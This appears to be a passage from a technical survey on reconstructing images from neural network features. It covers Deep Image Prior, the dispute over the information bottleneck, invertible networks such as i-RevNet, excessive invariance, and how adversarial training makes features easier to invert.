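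Dosovitskiy and Brox checked whether the decoder was copying its training data by comparing its reconstructions with the most similar training photographs. They found that it did more than retrieve them. This rules out copying whole photographs, but the decoder could still have invented a typical dog instead of reconstructing the one in the original image.

Showing several possible images would make the uncertainty visible again. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that adding random numbers to the decoder's input would not have achieved this, because the training data contain only one photograph for each set of features and nothing in the loss requires different outputs for the same features. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) proves that a method with one fixed output per input cannot both match its input exactly and achieve perfect realism. In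 the two-pixel example, a method that always output (3, 1) would produce a real photograph each time but never (1, 3), so its outputs as a group would not look like real photographs.

Invented detail is also a problem in image restoration, where it can mislead people in safety-critical work. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that locates the regions of a restored image where a network is prone to add such detail.

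### A prior that has seen no other pictures

In 2017 a different kind of prior offered clearer pictures without any training photographs. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used an image-generating network with random weights. The network f turns a fixed block of random numbers z into an image. To invert features Φ₀, the method adjusts the network's weights θ to minimize

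‖Φ(f_θ(z)) − Φ₀‖².

Here the search changes about two million weights, which in turn change the pixels, whereas the 2014 search changed each pixel directly. Because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, changing one weight alters many parts of the image in a similar way. Repeating textures are therefore easier to produce than an isolated wrong pixel.

With enough steps, the network can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise. It acts as a prior because it fits natural structure sooner than noise. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and random noise. The error fell much faster for the first two than for the last two. Stopping early therefore keeps the natural structure and leaves out most of the noise. When they fitted the network to a JPEG-compressed photograph,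 the result was largely free of blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but the artefacts had returned after 50,000 steps.

A longer version of the paper, again led by Ulyanov (2017), allows a rough comparison of this prior with others. The task was to enlarge five small test images by a factor of four, and accuracy was measured in PSNR.

| Prior | Average PSNR |
|---|---|
| None | 26.56 |
| Total variation (smoothness penalty) | 28.85 |
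| Untrained network | 29.89 |
| Network trained on many images (SRResNet) | 32.10 |

The untrained network did better than the smoothness penalty used in 2014, but training on other images added more than two points. The untrained network can fill a gap in a picture by continuing a texture from elsewhere in it, but Ulyanov and colleagues did not expect it to fill in a missing face, which requires knowledge of faces.

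They then inverted every main layer of AlexNet. The pictures were much clearer than those made with the smoothness penalty and less blurred than those of the 2015 decoder. The improvement over the smoothness penalty was greatest at FC6 and FC7, where the pictures often remained interpretable. Because the prior was not trained on images of animals, a recognizable animal must come from the features and AlexNet's own weights. It is therefore stronger evidence of what the network retains than a dog produced by a decoder trained on ImageNet.

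The comparison is limited because Ulyanov and colleagues judged the inversions by eye, reported no error measurements for them, and left out the 2016 decoder to show what was possible without a training set. The prior also depends on the design of the generating network. In tests on filling gaps in images, adding certain shortcuts between its layers made the results much worse. The method still searches for an image with matching features, so a clear object may be in the wrong place.

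### Recovering images from noisy features

The untrained network also made it possible to test how much damage features can take before the image is lost. In their 2025 study of noisy features, Onoo and colleagues chose it because a prior trained on photographs might have filled in what the noise had destroyed. They used ten noise levels, each set to move the features by a chosen distance c (1 minus the correlation). The noise variance σ² needed for this is

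σ² ≈ Var(h) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1),

where Var(h) is the variance of the original features. A distance of 0.7 therefore requires noise with about ten times the variance of the features themselves.

For each layer, they recorded the largest distance at which the reconstruction came within 0.1 of the original in pixels. The last column below shows this distance converted to noise using their formula. The counts are for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

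| Where the noise was added | Count of numbers | Largest distance | Noise variance ÷ feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (no VGG19) | 150,528 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| VGG19, conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 | 27 |
| VGG19, conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 | 20 |
| VGG19, conv3_1 | 802,816 | 0.73 | 13 |
| VGG19, conv4_1 | 401,408 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| VGG19, conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

The early and middle layers tolerate ten to twenty times as much noise as the prior can remove from pixels by itself, because their features are redundant. If 100 numbers all measure the same thing and each has independent noise with a variance of 10, their average has a noise variance of only 0.1. The first layer of VGG19 has about 21 numbers for every pixel value, while conv5_1 has fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, so it tolerates little noise. Onoo and colleagues found the same general link between feature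 count and noise tolerance in other networks, though it was weaker in the higher layers.

The tolerance also depended on the image. It was zero at every layer for images of pure random noise. It was higher for photographs that VGG19 classified correctly than for those it misclassified, especially in later layers, but this comparison used only eight photographs of each kind.

Onoo and colleagues conclude that an image corresponds to a broad region of feature space, not a single point. This holds for random noise, which mostly moves the features in directions that no change to an image would produce. Such changes need not affect the reconstruction, because no image matches them. A much smaller shift towards the features of another photograph could change the reconstruction completely. The experiment therefore shows that the early and middle layers store an image redundantly, but not that every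 set of features within the same distance represents the same image.

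## 2018: an accurate classifier that loses nothing until its last step

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a classifier that cannot lose any information about the image before its final step, and it was about as accurate on ImageNet as ordinary networks. A network can therefore classify well without losing information earlier. A common explanation of why deep networks classify well is that each layer discards some of the detail that doesn't matter for the class, such as the lighting or the exact position of a dog, until little more than the class remains. The inversion experiments had seemed to support this explanation, because reconstructions from AlexNet became blurrier or more scrambled with depth.

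### The information bottleneck

The common explanation also had a theory behind it. In 2015 Naftali Tishby, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Noga Zaslavsky proposed analysing networks by mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an input X and its features T,

I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log₂ [p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t))] = H(X) − H(X|T).

The entropy H(X) is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the input, and H(X|T) is the number still needed by someone who knows the features. Suppose that only four photographs exist, (3, 1), (1, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 5), all equally likely, and that the feature is the larger of the two pixels. Identifying a photograph takes two questions. Someone who knows the feature knows whether the larger value is 3 or 5 but not which pixel has it, and so needs only one more question. The mutual information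 is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

If Y is the correct class, the best features according to this theory minimize

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Under the information bottleneck, a network retains what helps to predict the class and as little else as possible, and the parameter β sets the balance between these two aims.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured both quantities while a tiny network was learning. The network had 12 inputs that were each 0 or 1, layers that narrowed from 12 units to 2, and a yes-or-no answer. Its units used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information in a layer, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's value fell into. They could include all 4,096 possible combinations of inputs.

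Training seemed to have a short first phase, in which the layers gained information about the class, and a much longer second phase, in which they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of ordinary training, which estimates each update from a small sample of the data. They believed the compression was largely why the networks didn't overfit, which would mean doing well on their training examples but badly on new ones.

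### What the bins measured

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) that the second phase depended on tanh. When they used ReLU instead, as AlexNet does, the hidden layers' information about the input only rose.

A model with a single hidden unit shows why. The unit computes tanh(wx) for a random input x. While the weight w is small, all the unit's values fall into a few bins near zero. As w grows, they spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, nearly all the values are close enough to −1 or 1 to fall into the two outermost bins, so the unit appears to hold only about one bit. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading out as w grows.

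Saxe and colleagues also trained a tanh network on all the data at every step, instead of on random samples, and found similar compression. Compression and good results on new inputs did not always occur together. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted somewhat, while a simple linear network did well on new data without compressing.

One of their experiments supported part of the theory. Of 100 inputs to a linear network, 30 mattered for the task and 70 were noise. The hidden layer's information about the noise inputs rose and then fell, although its total information about the input did not. So training can remove irrelevant detail, but here it did so while the network was still learning the task, not in a separate later phase.

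Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In a network of tanh units, almost any set of weights gives each of the 4,096 inputs its own features, even if the differences are tiny. The true mutual information is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training, and the falling curves come from the binning. With narrower bins, the measured values approached 12 bits. The falling curves do reflect clustering, because as training moves inputs of the same class closer together, more of them fall into the same bins.

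According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Tishby and his co-author replied in the public review of the critical paper that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still did not find the two phases. Another group did find them in a ReLU network, using its own estimator.

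Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose units could take only a limited number of values, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. Larger networks with many units per layer lost no information, even at low precision.

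The dispute remained unresolved. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still described training as a fitting phase followed by compression. (The 2017 paper spells the name Schwartz-Ziv.) Geiger's review, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), lists 20 sets of experiments, of which six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. Geiger concludes that most of these measurements reflect how tightly the features cluster or how small their range is, and that the evidence for a causal link between compression and good performance is weaker than the evidence against one.

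Even a perfect measurement of mutual information would not predict what a feature inversion recovers. Mutual information is unchanged by any reversible scrambling of the features, so it would be just as high if a layer encrypted the image. Later work on usable information addresses this gap.

### When a layer can be undone

For some layers, mathematics can settle whether they lose information. A single ReLU loses negative values, but a pair of them does not, because

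ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

For x = −4, the first term is 0 and the second is 4, so subtracting gives −4 again. If the outputs of a layer's filters before the ReLU determine the layer's input, and each filter has a partner with the opposite weights, the layer loses no information.

The general condition works in the same way. Suppose that a layer has n inputs and m units, and that unit i computes ReLU(φᵢ · x), where φᵢ is its list of weights. A unit with an output of zero reveals only that φᵢ · x is not positive. Each active unit gives the exact value of φᵢ · x, which is one linear equation for x, and n independent equations determine x completely. Freeman and Haider (2025), in *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval*, state the resulting theorem, which they credit to Puthawala and colleagues and to Haider and colleagues. All inputs have different features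 exactly when, for every x, the active units supply n independent equations. (Units exactly at the threshold count as active.)

With two inputs, three units whose weights point 120° apart fail this test. An input in the same direction as one unit's weights activates only that unit, which leaves one equation for two unknowns. Four units whose weights point left, right, up and down pass the test.

Bruna, Szlam and LeCun had already shown in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) that a ReLU layer without biases needs at least 2n units to give different features to every two different inputs, where n is the number of input values. Reversing the sign of an input turns off the active units and turns on the others, and each of these two groups must have at least n members. AlexNet's first convolution produces 290,400 numbers from 154,587 pixel values, slightly fewer than the 309,174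 needed. Leaving biases aside, its first ReLU step must therefore give the same features to some pairs of different inputs, though these need not be photographs.

An inverse is of little use if it magnifies small errors. Bruna and colleagues therefore looked for a lower Lipschitz bound, a number A for which

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≥ A ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. If A is above zero, no two inputs share the same features. If A = 0.5, two inputs whose features differ by 1 are at most 2 apart, so a small error in the features can cause only a small error in the recovered input.

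They calculated such bounds for pooling, including max-pooling, which they defined as taking the largest absolute value in each group. This discards the position of the maximum, but other groups contain overlapping measurements of the same input. With random filters and at least 4n groups, the maxima almost certainly determine the input, except for its overall sign. Enough measurements of what is in an image can therefore also reveal where it is.

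AlexNet does not have this redundancy. Its first pooling step leaves 69,984 numbers, fewer than half the number of pixel values. If pixel values can vary continuously, any continuous function that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in must give some different inputs the same output.

Knowing which images are likely can make up for missing measurements. In one experiment, Bruna and colleagues reduced images of handwritten digits to 100 numbers each and recovered them exactly from 130 pooled values, far fewer than the 400 in the theorem. Their method searched for an input that matched the pooled values, starting from an estimate based on the ten training digits with the most similar features. The training digits acted as an image prior, so the result does not show that 130 pooled values determine an arbitrary input.

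Freeman and Haider later improved the bounds for ReLU layers. For each input, there is a smallest factor by which the weights of the active units can multiply the size of a difference between two inputs. Let s be the lowest of these factors over all inputs. Freeman and Haider proved that the best possible A is between s/2 and s. The earlier guarantee, for a layer with m units, was s/√(2m), which becomes weaker as the layer gets wider. With 4,096 units, it is about s/90.

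The pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for which s is 1, shows why A can be smaller than s. The inputs 1 and −1 are 2 apart, but their features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are only 1.41 apart. The ratio of these distances, 0.71, is the best possible A for this layer.

These guarantees apply to one layer at a time and multiply across a chain of layers. For ten layers with A = 0.5, the guarantee for the whole chain is only 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A network can therefore have an exact inverse that is very unstable in practice.

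### A network that runs backwards

Jacobsen and colleagues did not need to check conditions on the weights, because every block of i-RevNet has an inverse whatever its weights are. A block splits the features into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b, b′ = a + F(b),

where F consists of three convolutions with ReLUs. The inverse is

b = a′, a = b′ − F(a′).

The inverse computes F again from the half that the block left unchanged, then subtracts the result, so F itself doesn't need to be invertible. Suppose that F(b) = b², which has no inverse because 2 and −2 both give 4. The block turns (a, b) = (5, 2) into (2, 5 + 4) = (2, 9). The inverse reads off b = 2, computes 2² = 4, and finds a = 9 − 4 = 5.

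Feistel ciphers, a standard design in cryptography, use the same structure. Gomez and colleagues had used it in 2017 to save memory while training a classifier called RevNet, but RevNet also contained max-pooling and other steps that have no inverse.

i-RevNet replaces those steps with a rearrangement of the numbers. Each 2 × 2 square of positions becomes a single position with four times as many channels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels and three colours becomes a grid of 112 × 112 positions with 12 numbers each, and both contain 150,528 numbers. After five such steps the grid has 7 × 7 positions with 3,072 numbers each, which is still 150,528 in total.

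The network can lose information only in its last step, when it averages each of the 3,072 channels over the 49 positions, applies a ReLU and calculates the scores for the 1,000 classes.

This describes the bijective version, in which every image has its own features and every possible set of features corresponds to some grid of pixels. The injective version adds channels of zeros at the start to make the layers wider. Each image still has its own features, but some sets of features do not correspond to any image. The table gives the top-1 error, the percentage of ImageNet test photographs for which the network's first guess was wrong.

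| Network | Top-1 error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (50 layers) | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet (56 layers) | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 26.7% | 29 million |

These experiments showed that a network could retain the whole image and still classify accurately. The injective network was as accurate as ResNet but had about seven times as many weights, while the bijective one was about the same size as ResNet but had an error rate two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues had not tried many settings and thought that further engineering would probably narrow the gap.

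The reconstructions from the last layer before the averaging were almost perfect. The average error was about 3 millionths of the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. For 10,000 images of random noise, it was 5 millionths. Both errors are close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. The reconstructions relied only on the features and the network's weights, with no help from an image prior. The results for noise confirm this, since a prior for natural images would not help recover random pixels.

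### Classifying without discarding

Because i-RevNet's layers lose no information, they must make the class easier to identify in some way other than removing irrelevant detail. Jacobsen and colleagues took the features at each depth, averaged them over all positions, and trained two simple classifiers on 100 of the ImageNet classes. One separated the classes with linear boundaries, and the other chose the class of the most similar training image. Both became steadily more accurate with depth, in i-RevNet as in an ordinary ResNet. The features of images in the same class were moving closer together and becoming easier to separate from those of other classes.

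They then kept only the directions in which the averaged features of the last layer varied most. Accuracy fell noticeably only when they kept about 200 or fewer of the 3,072 directions, so the information needed to identify the class was concentrated in a small part of the features. The features still contained the rest of the image, but the final classifier needed little of it. Later attacks on invertible networks exploited this.

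In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox mixed the FC6 features of two photographs, and their decoder produced a smooth change from one image to the other. Jacobsen and colleagues mixed features from i-RevNet and inverted them exactly by running the network backwards. The pictures in between were mostly recognizable but noisy. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the noise is consistent with the suspicion that the 2015 decoder had supplied some of the smoothness.

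### An exact but fragile inverse

An exact inverse may work only when the features are extremely precise. Consider the map

(a, b) → (a, 0.001b).

The map from (a, b) to (a, 0.001b) loses nothing, since dividing the second feature by 0.001 gives b back. But if noise changes each feature by 0.01, the recovered a is wrong by only 0.01, while the recovered b is wrong by 0.01/0.001 = 10. This sensitivity to noise makes inverting the map an ill-conditioned problem.

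The factors 1 and 0.001 are this map's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks small changes in different directions. Jacobsen and colleagues calculated the singular values of the bijective i-RevNet around one photograph, which they describe as typical. The network takes in 150,528 numbers and puts out the same number, so it has 150,528 singular values. The largest 1,000 accounted for 80% of the sum of all the squared singular values, and the largest 10,000 for 97%.

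The other 140,528 directions therefore share the remaining 3%. By root-mean-square average, the network stretches changes in the top 1,000 directions about 60 times as much as changes in the others. It may stretch changes in the weakest directions far less than the average for those others.

The inverse formula still works because it uses the features at full precision. It subtracts almost exactly what the forward pass added, so rounding errors stay small. Rounding the features to a few digits, or adding a little noise, could greatly change the recovered image.

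A feature-matching search would have the same difficulty here as with the faint traces of colour in AlexNet's logits. The mismatch it usually leaves between the features could hide large changes in the weak directions, so it might return a scrambled image even though i-RevNet's features specify the original exactly. Binning the features or adding noise to them could also hide those directions, making the network appear to compress its input when it doesn't.

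### Whether ordinary networks lose information

i-RevNet refutes the claim that a network must discard information layer by layer to classify photographs well. It does not show that nothing needs to go in the end, because its own last step reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 scores. Nor does it show that ordinary networks retain everything, since they contain the pooling steps that i-RevNet leaves out.

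However, the grids of pixels for which AlexNet's first pooling step gives the same output might never occur as photographs. Geiger notes that convolutional layers seem to give every image in a dataset different features throughout training. But telling apart the relatively few images in a dataset requires much less information than recovering their pixels, so a layer could give each image different features and still lose its fine detail.

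Liu, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Are Deep Neural Architectures Losing Information?*, make the stronger claim that any network without an inverse loses information about its input. This is true if at least two inputs that actually occur share the same features. They also built an invertible network for restoring damaged images, where fine detail matters more than in classification. On photographs of faces with moderate noise, it scored a PSNR of 31.08, against 30.59 for U-Net, a common network with almost six times as many weights. The two designs differ in many ways, so the better score may not be due to invertibility.

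The 2015 comparison between AlexNet and autoencoders is more direct evidence about ordinary classifiers, but i-RevNet suggests one way it could overstate how much information they lose. AlexNet may have kept some details but shrunk them so much that the decoder could not recover them.

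## 2018 to 2023: images that a network treats as the same

An invertible classifier keeps all the information in an image until its last step, but its answer depends on only a small part of that information. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues used this to make images that look like one photograph but get exactly the same class scores as another.

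### The scores of one image and the rest of another

Their network resembles i-RevNet but has a simpler ending. A reversible transformation takes the place of i-RevNet's averaging step, and 1,000 of the resulting numbers serve directly as the logits. The features of an image x therefore have two parts,

F(x) = (z_s, z_n),

where z_s holds the logits and z_n holds all the remaining numbers, which the classifier ignores. F has an exact inverse, which needs both parts. On ImageNet, the network's first guess was wrong for 29.5% of the test photographs, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for an 18-layer ResNet.

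To build a test image, Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits of one photograph, x₁, and the remaining features of another, x₂, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s(x₁), z_n(x₂)).

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, its features are F(a, b) = (a + b, a − b), and the classifier uses only the sum. The image (5, 1) has the features (6, 4), and the image (1, 3) has the features (4, −2). Combining the sum from the first with the difference from the second gives (6, −2), the features of the image (2, 4). This image looks much more like (1, 3) than (5, 1), but the classifier cannot distinguish it from (5, 1).

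The real network behaved the same way. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the joined image looked like x₂, with occasional coloured artefacts, but the network gave it the same output as x₁, including all 1,000 probabilities on ImageNet. The method could pair almost any picture with almost any scores. An image prior or an imperfect search cannot explain this result, because the method uses neither.

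Ordinary networks have no exact inverse, so for a ResNet-152 the researchers started from one photograph and adjusted its pixels for 3,000 steps to match the logits of another. Here too, images with very different content ended up with nearly the same logits.

Researchers already knew about adversarial examples, photographs with a tiny change that a person can't see but that can change a classifier's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues described the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which a change makes a person see a different class but leaves the network's output the same. The joined image is an example of both, because it looks much like x₂ but gets a different answer, and looks completely different from x₁ but gets the same answer.

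### Why training allows this

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. For each image, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is low once the logits predict the class well, so training does not push the network to use the rest of the evidence.

They illustrate this with points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. The task is to identify which sphere a point lies on. A classifier that leaves out one coordinate when measuring each point's distance from the centre can still be right about every point in a large random test. But changing only the ignored coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one.

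The digits gave more direct evidence. A separate classifier trained only on the ignored numbers z_n misclassified 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network's own logits, so the ignored numbers identified the digit just as well as the logits did.

Their remedy adds this separate classifier to the training. It learns to predict the class y from z_n, while the network learns to make it fail:

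min over the network, max over the separate classifier: −log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n).

Here p is the probability that the logits give to the correct class, and q is the probability that the separate classifier gives to it. Because the network is invertible, it preserves all the information about the class, so any that is no longer in z_n must be in the logits. Another term in the loss pushes the logits and z_n toward statistical independence.

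After this training, joining two digits changed the style of the handwriting but not the digit. The separate classifier's error rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, and the logits were no less accurate than before. But random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time, so z_n still contained a good deal of information about the class.

Jacobsen and colleagues also trained networks on digits with an added clue to the class. In one version, the clue was the position of a single marked pixel, which the test images lacked. In the other, the clue was a background texture specific to each class, and the test images had random textures. All the networks made almost no errors on the training images.

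| Errors on the test images | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped, but the network still relied heavily on the added clue. These tests also used only digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

Jacobsen and colleagues concluded from the joined images that the logits contain only a small fraction of the information that people use to tell classes apart. This is compatible with the coloured apples that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered from AlexNet's logits, because a decoder learns from ordinary photographs, whereas the joined images were constructed deliberately. Given the logits of a joined image, a decoder would return a picture like x₁, because it receives nothing from x₂. The logits can be a good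 guide to the content of an ordinary photograph even though they do not guarantee it.

### Adversarial training

The most common defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which solves

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y) ].

For each training photograph x with class y, the inner step looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the loss L the most. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. E is the average over the training set. A classifier trained this way is also called robust.

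In 2019 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that this training also makes networks much easier to invert. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compares a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They set ε to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and used a seven-step search to find the worst change. A change of size 3, spread evenly over a 224 × 224-pixel image, moves each colour value by only about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

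| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Correct on ordinary photographs | Correct on attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 57.9% | 35.2% |

They inverted the penultimate layer, the list of features from which the network calculates its logits. Starting from a photograph x₁, they looked for the change δ that minimizes

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R stands for the features of this layer and x₂ is the target photograph. This is the search of 2014 without any image prior. For the standard network, the result had nearly the same features as the target but usually still looked like the starting photograph. For the robust network, it looked like the target, whichever photograph the search started from. The robust network also gave recognizable pictures when the search started from random noise, but the standard one did not.

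One possible explanation is that adversarial training only prevents small changes from having a large effect, so the search has to change the photograph slightly more to match the target's features without making it look like the target. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by limiting how much the search could change the starting photograph. Small changes were enough to match the target's features closely in the standard network, but the robust network allowed a close match only when the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, some visible features of the target appeared in the picture.

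With the robust network, the search also recovered images unlike the training data. Most experiments used networks trained on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, but the search still recovered objects outside these groups and even artificial patterns. The network therefore does not need to have learned what a particular object looks like for the search to recover it.

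Engstrom and colleagues also mixed the features of two photographs and searched for images that matched the mixtures. With the robust network, the resulting images changed plausibly from one photograph to the other. This smoothness could not have come from a decoder, as it might have in 2015, because the method did not use one.

The pictures are good evidence about robust networks because no image prior could have added the objects. But adversarial training changes a network's features, so the pictures show little about standard networks.

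### More information or a better search

A search can succeed for two reasons. The features may contain more information about the image, or their gradients may lead the search to a better picture. Suppose that one feature of a standard network is

c + 50n,

where c is the strength of something visible, such as a zebra's stripes, and n is the strength of a fine pattern that nobody would notice. To raise this feature by 10, gradient descent changes n by about 0.2 and c by only 0.004, so the picture looks the same as before. Suppose that the feature becomes c + 0.1n after adversarial training. The search now changes c by 9.9, and the stripes appear.

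Whether the robust feature also contains more information about the stripes depends on the photographs. If n is 0 in all of them, either feature gives c exactly, and only the search has improved. If n varies between −1 and 1, the robust network retains more about the stripes, because a robust feature of 60 narrows c to between 59.9 and 60.1, while a standard feature of 60 is consistent with any c from 10 to 110.

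A trained decoder can help distinguish these cases because it does not follow the classifier's gradients. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Piotr Teterwak and colleagues used one to reconstruct images from the 1,000 logits of each of three ImageNet classifiers: a robust ResNet-152, a standard ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3, which has a different architecture.

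Their decoder is a version of BigGAN, an image generator that normally receives the name of a class and a list of random numbers. Teterwak and colleagues gave it the logits z instead of the class name, along with 120 random numbers. The logits control the decoder by rescaling its internal values. At each normalization step, the decoder replaces a value v with

γ(z) × (v − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(z),

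where γ and β are small networks that learn how the logits should affect each channel. The output is an image of 64 × 64 pixels.

The decoder of 2016 had needed a balance of three losses. The new one learns from a discriminator alone, which receives both an image x and the logits, and calculates

D(x, z) = (w + Wz) · Ψ(x).

Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the image. The term with w measures how real the image looks, and the term with Wz measures how well it fits the logits, so a realistic picture of the wrong scene gets a low score.

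### What people preferred

Teterwak and colleagues showed four people an original image with two reconstructions and asked which was closer to it. Each comparison used 64 images.

| Comparison | Choices |
|---|---|
| New decoder or 2016 decoder, both on the robust ResNet | 87.5% to 12.5% |
| Robust or standard ResNet, both with the new decoder | 76.5% to 23.5% |
| Standard ResNet or Inception, both with the new decoder | 52.7% to 47.3% |

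The decoder made better pictures from the robust network's logits without using the classifier's gradients, so the gradients cannot be why they were better. This answers the question about gradients, at least in part. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that the robust logits contain more information about the image, but the experiment shows only that a decoder of this kind can recover more from them.

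The result for ResNet and Inception is too close to 50% to mean much. Four people each judged 64 images, making 256 choices in total, and 52.7% is 135 of them. Random guessing could easily produce that number.

They also measured LPIPS, a distance between the deep features of two images that usually agrees well with human judgements of similarity. Lower values mean the images are more alike.

| Reconstruction | LPIPS distance to the original |
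|---|---|
| Robust ResNet, 2016 decoder | 0.309 |
| Robust ResNet, new decoder | 0.314 |
| Standard ResNet, new decoder | 0.376 |
| Inception, new decoder | 0.388 |

LPIPS matches the people's judgements on everything except the two decoders, where it scores the older one slightly better, probably because that 2016 decoder was trained to minimize a very similar distance. The people's clear preference for the newer decoder is better evidence here. By eye, the 2016 decoder captured colour and texture well, but it blurred a rabbit and made dog breeds hard to tell apart.

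### Changing the noise, the logits and the image

With the same logits but new random numbers, the decoder often mirrored the picture or slightly changed an object's pose, size and position. The random numbers had a larger effect with the standard network than with the robust one, which is further evidence that the robust logits determine more of the image. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the decoder can miss subtler invariances if the discriminator has not learned to detect that kind of variation. A detail may therefore stay the same across the pictures even if the logits do not determine it.

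Multiplying all the logits by the same number, between a half and two, changed little besides the contrast and sharpness of the robust network's reconstructions. Their content depended on the relative sizes of the logits. In the standard network's reconstructions, this scaling also changed some of the content, such as the shape of a coral reef.

The decoder had learned only from ImageNet photographs, but it also produced recognizable versions of small images from other collections, including handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It did this much better with the robust logits. These results are strong evidence that the shapes came from the logits, not from the decoder's training. But when Teterwak and colleagues turned photographs on their side, the textures survived and the animals came out badly distorted. Either the classifier or the decoder could be responsible, since both had trained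 almost entirely on upright animals.

### Pictures of misclassified images

Reconstructions from logits looked about as faithful for misclassified images as for correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues infer that the mistakes come from badly placed boundaries between classes, not from features that describe the wrong object, such as a cat when the image shows a dog. Vondrick and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about HOG's false alarms.

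After an adversarial attack on the standard network, the reconstruction of a fire engine had a different colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. In the robust network's reconstructions, objects remained largely intact even when the attack had changed the predicted class.

Teterwak and colleagues then fed reconstructions of 500 images from 50 classes back into the classifiers and counted how often the class stayed the same.

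| Classifier | Original classified correctly | Original misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| Standard ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

The classifier assigned a different class to about half of the reconstructions of images it had classified correctly. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had usually kept the class for over 80% of images. The decoder's reconstructions look much more like the originals, but many are not pre-images even in the loose sense of getting the same class.

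The table also weakens the conclusion about misclassified images. Their reconstructions look just as good but keep the class less often, so the reconstructions must lack something that affects the classifier's output.

### Other evidence on robust features

In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. They trained the same simple decoder on standard and robust features, with three losses. The table gives the pixel accuracy of the reconstructions as PSNR.

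| Loss used to train the decoder | Standard AlexNet | Robust AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 17.56 | 19.90 |
| Pixels and features | 14.46 | 17.18 |
| Pixels, features and discriminator | 15.06 | 17.23 |

The first row best separates the effect of the information in the features from the effect of the network's gradients. Its loss compares only pixels, so AlexNet's gradients play no part in training the decoder, and the robust features still gave an improvement of 2.3 dB, or roughly 40% less squared error. In the other two rows, the loss compares features computed by the same AlexNet, so its gradients affect the decoder's training. The only measurement that favoured the standard network was LPIPS with the full loss, at 0.547 against 0.567.

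With VGG-16, too, the less accurate classifier had features that were easier to invert. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues found that reconstructions from the robust version were 2.7 dB better than those from the standard one, but the robust version classified only 48.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 65.0% for the standard version.

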